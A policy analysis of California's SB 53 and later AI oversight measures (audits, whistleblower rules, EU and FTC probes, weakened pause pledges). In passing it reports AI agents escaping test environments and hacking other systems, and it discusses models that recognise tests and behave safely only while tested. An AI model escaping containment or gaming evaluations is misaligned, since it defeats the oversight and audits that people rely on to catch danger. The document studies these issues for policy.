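After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a group of experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) to guide the state's next attempt. It bases its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". SB 53 followed a few months later.

The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors explains this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to address this by requiring companies to produce evidence about their risks, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. On this view, it is unfair to judge SB 53 as a finished system for controlling AI companies.

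The November 2026 report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says California still needs to build up its capacity to test and assess models and to respond to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over the work of developing more capable AI. A year after Newsom signed the law, some basic questions were still open, such as how detailed a company's framework has to be.

So far, California has mostly trusted companies to comply, because it still depends on their own reports and on the attorney general to suspect violations. ARI quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

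The legislature also made the law harder to update. Earlier drafts let the attorney general write rules about key definitions, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank FPF. In the final version, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature. If a dangerous new kind of model falls outside the definitions, lawmakers have to pass another bill to cover it.

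### How far does whistleblower protection reach?

Employees can notice problems that an occasional visitor would miss. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency responsible for catching such frauds, 7%.

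SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a member of OpenAI's safety team, but it may not include an engineer who maintains a storage system, even if she is the first to notice that agents are using it to escape. Contractors aren't covered. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

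Supporters of the narrower version can point out that California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government. This would help the engineer if the company had violated its own framework, but not necessarily if she had found a danger that the framework allows. SB 53 does protect some reports of danger when nobody has broken a law, but the danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. An employee would have to decide whether a danger qualifies before knowing whether a court would agree.

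SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, although much of what the public knows about safety disputes at AI companies has come from former staff who spoke publicly.

The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It covers contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it is unclear how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco. In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect contractors as well as employees at AI companies.

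Paying whistleblowers might encourage more reports than protection from retaliation alone. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward, and someone who reports a frontier developer may be giving up shares worth millions of dollars. Rewards would be hard to set for catastrophic risk, though, because a successful warning might prevent harm without recovering any money.

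### Which stronger checks are on the way?

| Check | Status in December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | A yearly third-party audit of each large frontier developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | State-approved organizations that can review models for safety risks |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence |
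| California's November recommendations | Proposal | State safety standards, continuing outside checks, emergency shutdown and limits on recursive self-improvement |
| California's Assure Act | Bill | Outside auditors inside major AI companies |
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Power to evaluate, restrict or withdraw models, and to fine developers |

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Auditors will mainly check whether a developer has followed its framework. That is still an advance on SB 53, because someone outside the company will look for violations every year, even if no journalist has noticed one.

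California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a supply of approved checkers, but they don't seem to make any developer hire one. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued the same month he signed the laws, describes SB 813 as a way to certify independent reviewers and AB 1405 as a way to regulate auditors. Some coverage makes the laws sound stronger than they are, such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, whose headline suggests that companies must now have audits.

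An early draft of SB 813 would have encouraged developers to seek certification by helping certified ones defend themselves against lawsuits over harm their models caused. That incentive could easily backfire, because a company that wants legal protection has a strong reason to look for the most lenient reviewer, as Gujarat's factories did.

Newsom's executive order also asked experts how to update the state's AI laws, and the state published their recommendations on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release, describes four main changes:

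- The state would set minimum safety standards for AI companies, which now largely set their own.
- Independent organizations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

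This system would be very different from SB 53. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack began during training, so outside checks at that stage might have caught it. Newsom is also proposing a shutdown requirement, two years after he vetoed a bill that contained one. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to act on them.

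One bill, the Assure Act, appeared within three weeks. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes auditors stationed inside the companies, much as the NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant. An auditor working at OpenAI every day might have heard about the July storage outage before the tests resumed. However, the inspectors at Davis-Besse also worked on site and still missed the corrosion.

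### What are European and federal officials doing?

The European Commission already has many of the powers that California is considering. If a developer's answers aren't good enough, the Commission can itself evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%" (August 2026) describes the powers that took effect on August 2.

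By early December 2026, the Commission hadn't opened a formal investigation of any frontier developer under the AI Act. Reuters (December 2026) cited a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the EU could inspect the model a company sells but might have little power over a more dangerous one that the company only tests. The Commission could reply that a developer must manage a model's risks throughout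 its life, and these investigations may be the first real test of that argument.

In the United States, the FTC has used powers much older than any AI law to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies as part of the investigation, which began in the summer, according to CBS News's "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models, according to Axios's "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe" (October 2026).

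If that happened, it would be an example of integration, but SB 53 and the EU AI Act would not have caused it. The FTC can compel evidence that California's routine reports leave out, but it polices unfair and deceptive practices, so a developer that had openly described a dangerous practice might have less to fear from the FTC than one that had exaggerated its safeguards.

### Would the Gujarat design work for AI?

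In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. That comparison is worrying because, as Duflo and colleagues point out in the Gujarat study, companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

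The Gujarat design addresses this conflict of interest. California could charge every frontier developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign an approved auditor to each company. A second team could then repeat a fifth of the auditor's tests on a saved copy of the same model. Auditors would need more than a year at each company because they would have to learn complicated systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this kind of work.

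Finding enough auditors would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers could use. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and randomly assigning them achieves little if there are only three to choose from. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so they will be competing for many of the same people. The EU Code excuses developers from outside evaluation if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

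The companies and the state also recruit from this small group. The Carnegie report has thirteen authors, one of whom now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives reports under SB 53. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient, even if someone else pays for the audit. A guaranteed fee might attract more people to auditing, but it wouldn't remove this incentive.

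The lack of settled tests is an even bigger problem, because a recheck works only if there is a right answer. Two laboratories that measure the same wastewater should get similar results, but two teams testing whether a model could help someone make a virus may disagree in good faith because one gave the model better tools or spent longer on the problem. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy could then do harm, because they would earn more by copying the standard method than by looking for a danger nobody else had considered.

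Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters properly that day. An AI model that recognizes tests could likewise behave safely only while it is being tested. This problem is harder to solve, because the model might recognize a test even if the company had no warning of the inspection.

Rechecks would still be useful for simpler questions with clear answers. An auditor could establish whether the company ran all the tests it reported, whether it left out bad results, and whether its monitoring software was on. The check on monitoring software would have mattered at OpenAI in July.

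Secrecy seems less of an obstacle. Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak model weights or research plans, and a second team would double the number of outsiders with access. But auditors in Gujarat sent their reports only to the plant and the regulator, and those reports still changed what plants did. An AI audit could work the same way if officials read it and could act on it. The public would have to trust those officials, which is harder if it never sees even a summary.

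The Gujarat design doesn't help with audits that only check whether a company kept its own promises. Auditors in Gujarat compared pollution with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of dust per cubic meter of air. If each plant had written its own limit, honest auditors could have certified very dirty plants. An Illinois auditor will have the same problem, because developers set their own thresholds. State-set standards, like those in California's November recommendations, would address this. But officials would have to decide what test results are acceptable, and nobody has worked that out yet.

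Honest auditing also depends on a regulator that will act on the results. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants. The fines that enforce Illinois's audit requirement are tiny for companies of this size.

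## Can binding rules make internal safety practice worse?

A company that faces a fine for breaking its promises may promise less, and staff who fear a lawsuit may stop writing down their concerns. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. Competition explains that decision much better than the law does, despite the timing. Most of the other evidence that rules can harm safety work inside AI companies comes from the companies' own voluntary policies, which create some of the same pressures as a law.

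### Do companies promise less once promises are enforceable?

Suppose a developer promises six weeks of testing for each model and usually manages five. Falling short is embarrassing while the promise is voluntary, but once the state can fine the company for that, its lawyers will suggest promising four weeks, or just "appropriate" testing. The safety team can then no longer cite the six-week promise in arguments about the schedule.

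The Midas Project thinks Anthropic responded to SB 53 in this way, because Anthropic's legal framework sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. But Anthropic's more detailed promises remained in its voluntary policy, so having two documents didn't by itself reduce what the company had promised the public.

The pledges to pause are a better test because companies did weaken them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had done so by June 2026.

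| Company | Earlier pledge | Later version | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards weren't ready | A hold is one possible response | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Release nothing above "medium" risk and stop developing anything above "high", after safeguards | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | April 2025 |
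| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fell behind | Delay only in certain competitive situations | February 2026 |
| Meta | Stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk | Executives decide whether to require more tests or safeguards, or approve release | April 2026 |

OpenAI made its new exception conditional on acknowledging the change publicly, keeping its safeguards stronger than its rivals', and not raising the overall risk of severe harm. It also kept the rule that later led it to pause some work on Astra.

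Anthropic's change is the best documented. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reproduces the original wording, which said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover a competitor about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

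Many people nevertheless thought the pledge was firm. In a LessWrong comment on the post announcing the change, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post and led the rewrite of the policy, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

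Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises that the company will delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

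### Law, competition or a change of mind?

The law is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. By the time Anthropic dropped the pledge, it had moved its legal duties into a separate framework, so it probably couldn't have been fined for breaking the pledge. Anthropic dropped the pledge openly, having praised SB 53 in December 2025 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

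In the new policy, Anthropic explains the change mostly by competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the competition explanation is oversimplified but not wrong.

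Anthropic had also changed its mind about what tests could show. It had expected a fairly clear moment when a model became dangerous (Anthropic, 2026). But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and longer studies didn't show that the risk was high either. The later levels of the old policy would probably also have required protection against government hackers. In a report, the research organization RAND judged its own highest level of protection "currently not possible". Karnofsky thinks meeting such requirements in time could have meant pausing for years, and he gives design flaws like these as his main reason for the rewrite.

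Unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they don't explain why Anthropic wouldn't wait until it knew whether its model was dangerous. A company with no rivals could pause until then. Waiting was unattractive because other companies would carry on, so competition must be a large part of the explanation.

The timing is also evidence against SB 53 as a general cause, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their pledges before Newsom signed it. They could have been preparing for the EU AI Act, which was already law, but OpenAI explicitly tied its exception to rivals' behavior. The legal explanation fits Meta best, because it changed its framework three months after SB 53 made such promises enforceable. However, Meta had also recently reshuffled its leadership.

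Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry that other developers will copy the looser pledge without the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced with it. They also argue that, if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The case then becomes an argument for stronger rules, because a pause requirement that covered every developer would remove most of Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly describes a voluntary system weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

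Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic voluntarily postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

### Can a fine replace a conscience?

In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, just under $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at the six centers roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine.

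One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as something they had bought. Another is that parents hadn't known how the center would react to lateness, and the fine taught them that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Both could apply to SB 53. For example, an executive who once worried about how the public might react to a broken promise can now look up the maximum fine.

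The size of the incentive seems to matter. In "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (2000), the same two economists gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students with no bonus answered about 28 correctly, those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer about 23, and those offered one shekel about 35. If companies behave similarly, Europe's larger fines are less likely than California's to weaken existing motives. But a student's pride in a test score is very different from a company's reasons for delaying a product, and a company that breaks the law faces consequences beyond the fine.

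Companies can also treat the legal minimum as a target even when their motivation hasn't dropped. The clearest example in AI is Microsoft's switch to yearly framework reviews. Karnofsky describes a related problem, in which staff who find a requirement unreasonable try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

But Karnofsky also gives an example of a written commitment motivating staff. Anthropic's old policy required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies selling the model used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and he believes the work wouldn't have succeeded without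 something like the policy.

The next level of safeguards didn't have this effect, because the goals seemed out of reach. According to Karnofsky, staff lost their sense of urgency and could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive soon. Karnofsky has an interest in defending the policy he rewrote, but his account is more believable because it credits the old policy with a real success.

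### Will people still write down bad news?

An engineer who thinks a safeguard will fail should put that in writing so that her managers see it. If the safeguard does fail, a lawyer suing the company could use her email as evidence. The company's lawyers may therefore tell her to raise such concerns by phone, and the warning may never reach anyone who could act on it.

Something like this may have happened at Meta. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former employees had told Congress that company lawyers screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. The employees attributed the screening to a 2021 leak of other internal research. Meta denied suppressing research. The case involves lawsuits and bad publicity more than rules about risk planning, but SB 53 could create the same fear.

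Risk assessments can also become less honest if a high estimate automatically costs the company money, as happened at the German banks. Under Anthropic's old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced a pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he thinks Anthropic never made an unreasonable decision. That policy was voluntary, and a legal duty to pause could easily create more pressure.

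Aviation has a partial solution. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA started a reporting program the next year, but pilots didn't want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

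Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they can't show how common a mistake is, but they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

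SB 53 has no similar offer of leniency. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after the company had published a long account of it. Other developers may decide that shorter accounts are safer, though so far this is only a plausible fear.

The aviation model would need changes to work for AI. It protects a pilot who misreads an instrument but not an airline that skips maintenance, and a developer likewise shouldn't escape a penalty for negligence just by reporting it. Anonymity would also be difficult, since anyone reading about an escaped agent could probably guess which of a handful of companies had trained it. Still, an engineer might tell a body like NASA about a near miss that she wouldn't mention in an email.

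Writing for outsiders can also make a company more careful. Karnofsky worked on a report explaining Anthropic's safeguards in May 2025 and found that gathering the evidence in one place revealed the safeguards' biggest weaknesses. When colleagues later proposed loosening a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### How much time does compliance take?

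The people who understand a model's tests well enough to report on them are often the ones who should be improving them. Anthropic ran into this problem under its voluntary policy, which originally required a full assessment every three months. The company changed the interval to six months in October 2024 because frequent testing was crowding out more comprehensive testing and better methods.

A requirement can also push experts toward the wrong problem. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic may have neglected less glamorous security work because it focused on preventing the theft of model weights, including by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries more generally that policies like this take up the time of the employees who care most about safety.

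It is harder to find evidence that the new laws have made internal safety practice worse. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it expected the law to formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, which suggests a modest burden. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI complained about cost and delays from new security for training and testing, but that security is itself a safety measure.

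No frontier developer seems to have published how many hours its safety staff spend on legal documents. If a company assigned ten of its 200 safety staff to this work, it would lose 5% of its total safety staff time unless it hired replacements. These companies can easily afford more writers, but writers can't replace the few researchers who can interpret a strange test result. The effect on safety work therefore depends on how much of the legal work needs those researchers.

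### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

Darren Kimura, the AI control executive who thought OpenAI's request for stronger rules could protect it from smaller competitors, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology, policies and review committees would all slow development. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

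Privacy law provides some evidence for this concern. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the GDPR took effect, and were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, though this increase had faded by the end of 2018.

The usual reply is that SB 53 exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. This reply is weaker in Europe, where Article 55 has no revenue threshold, and it would become weaker in California if the state extended its rules to more companies. Even so, any company that can afford to train a model above either law's computing threshold can probably afford some compliance staff.

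Protecting large companies from competition wouldn't necessarily make them less safe. In the simple race model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors make a disaster less likely. The more serious danger is that large companies will shape the rules around what they already do, so that the rules never force them to improve. SB 53 partly fits this description, but OpenAI lobbied against it, so the companies didn't simply write the law they wanted. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also criticized OpenAI for reversing its position on Illinois's legislation within a month.

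### Which harms have appeared in AI companies?

| Possible harm | Evidence from AI companies | Rule that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies promise less | Documented for the split between legal and voluntary frameworks; competition better explains most of the weaker pause pledges | Minimum safeguards set by the state |
| The legal minimum becomes the target | Documented for Microsoft's review schedule | Minimums that rise as methods improve |
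| Fines displace other motives | Plausible only | Penalties large enough to affect a launch decision |
| Records become less frank | Pressure on risk assessments documented under a voluntary policy; plausible under the new laws | Confidential reporting of near misses, with penalties for concealing serious incidents |
| Paperwork diverts safety staff | Documented under a voluntary policy; unmeasured under the new laws | One report that several governments accept, due when a model changes substantially |
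| Large companies gain an advantage | Plausible only | Revenue thresholds, and standards that large companies don't write themselves |

Some of these remedies would make other problems worse. If California forbade companies to weaken their frameworks, for example, companies would be even more careful about what they promised. Minimum safeguards set by the state avoid this problem because they don't depend on what a company chooses to promise. But if officials set a minimum that nobody can meet, as Anthropic did with its highest security levels, every developer will have a reason to insist that its models aren't dangerous enough to need it.
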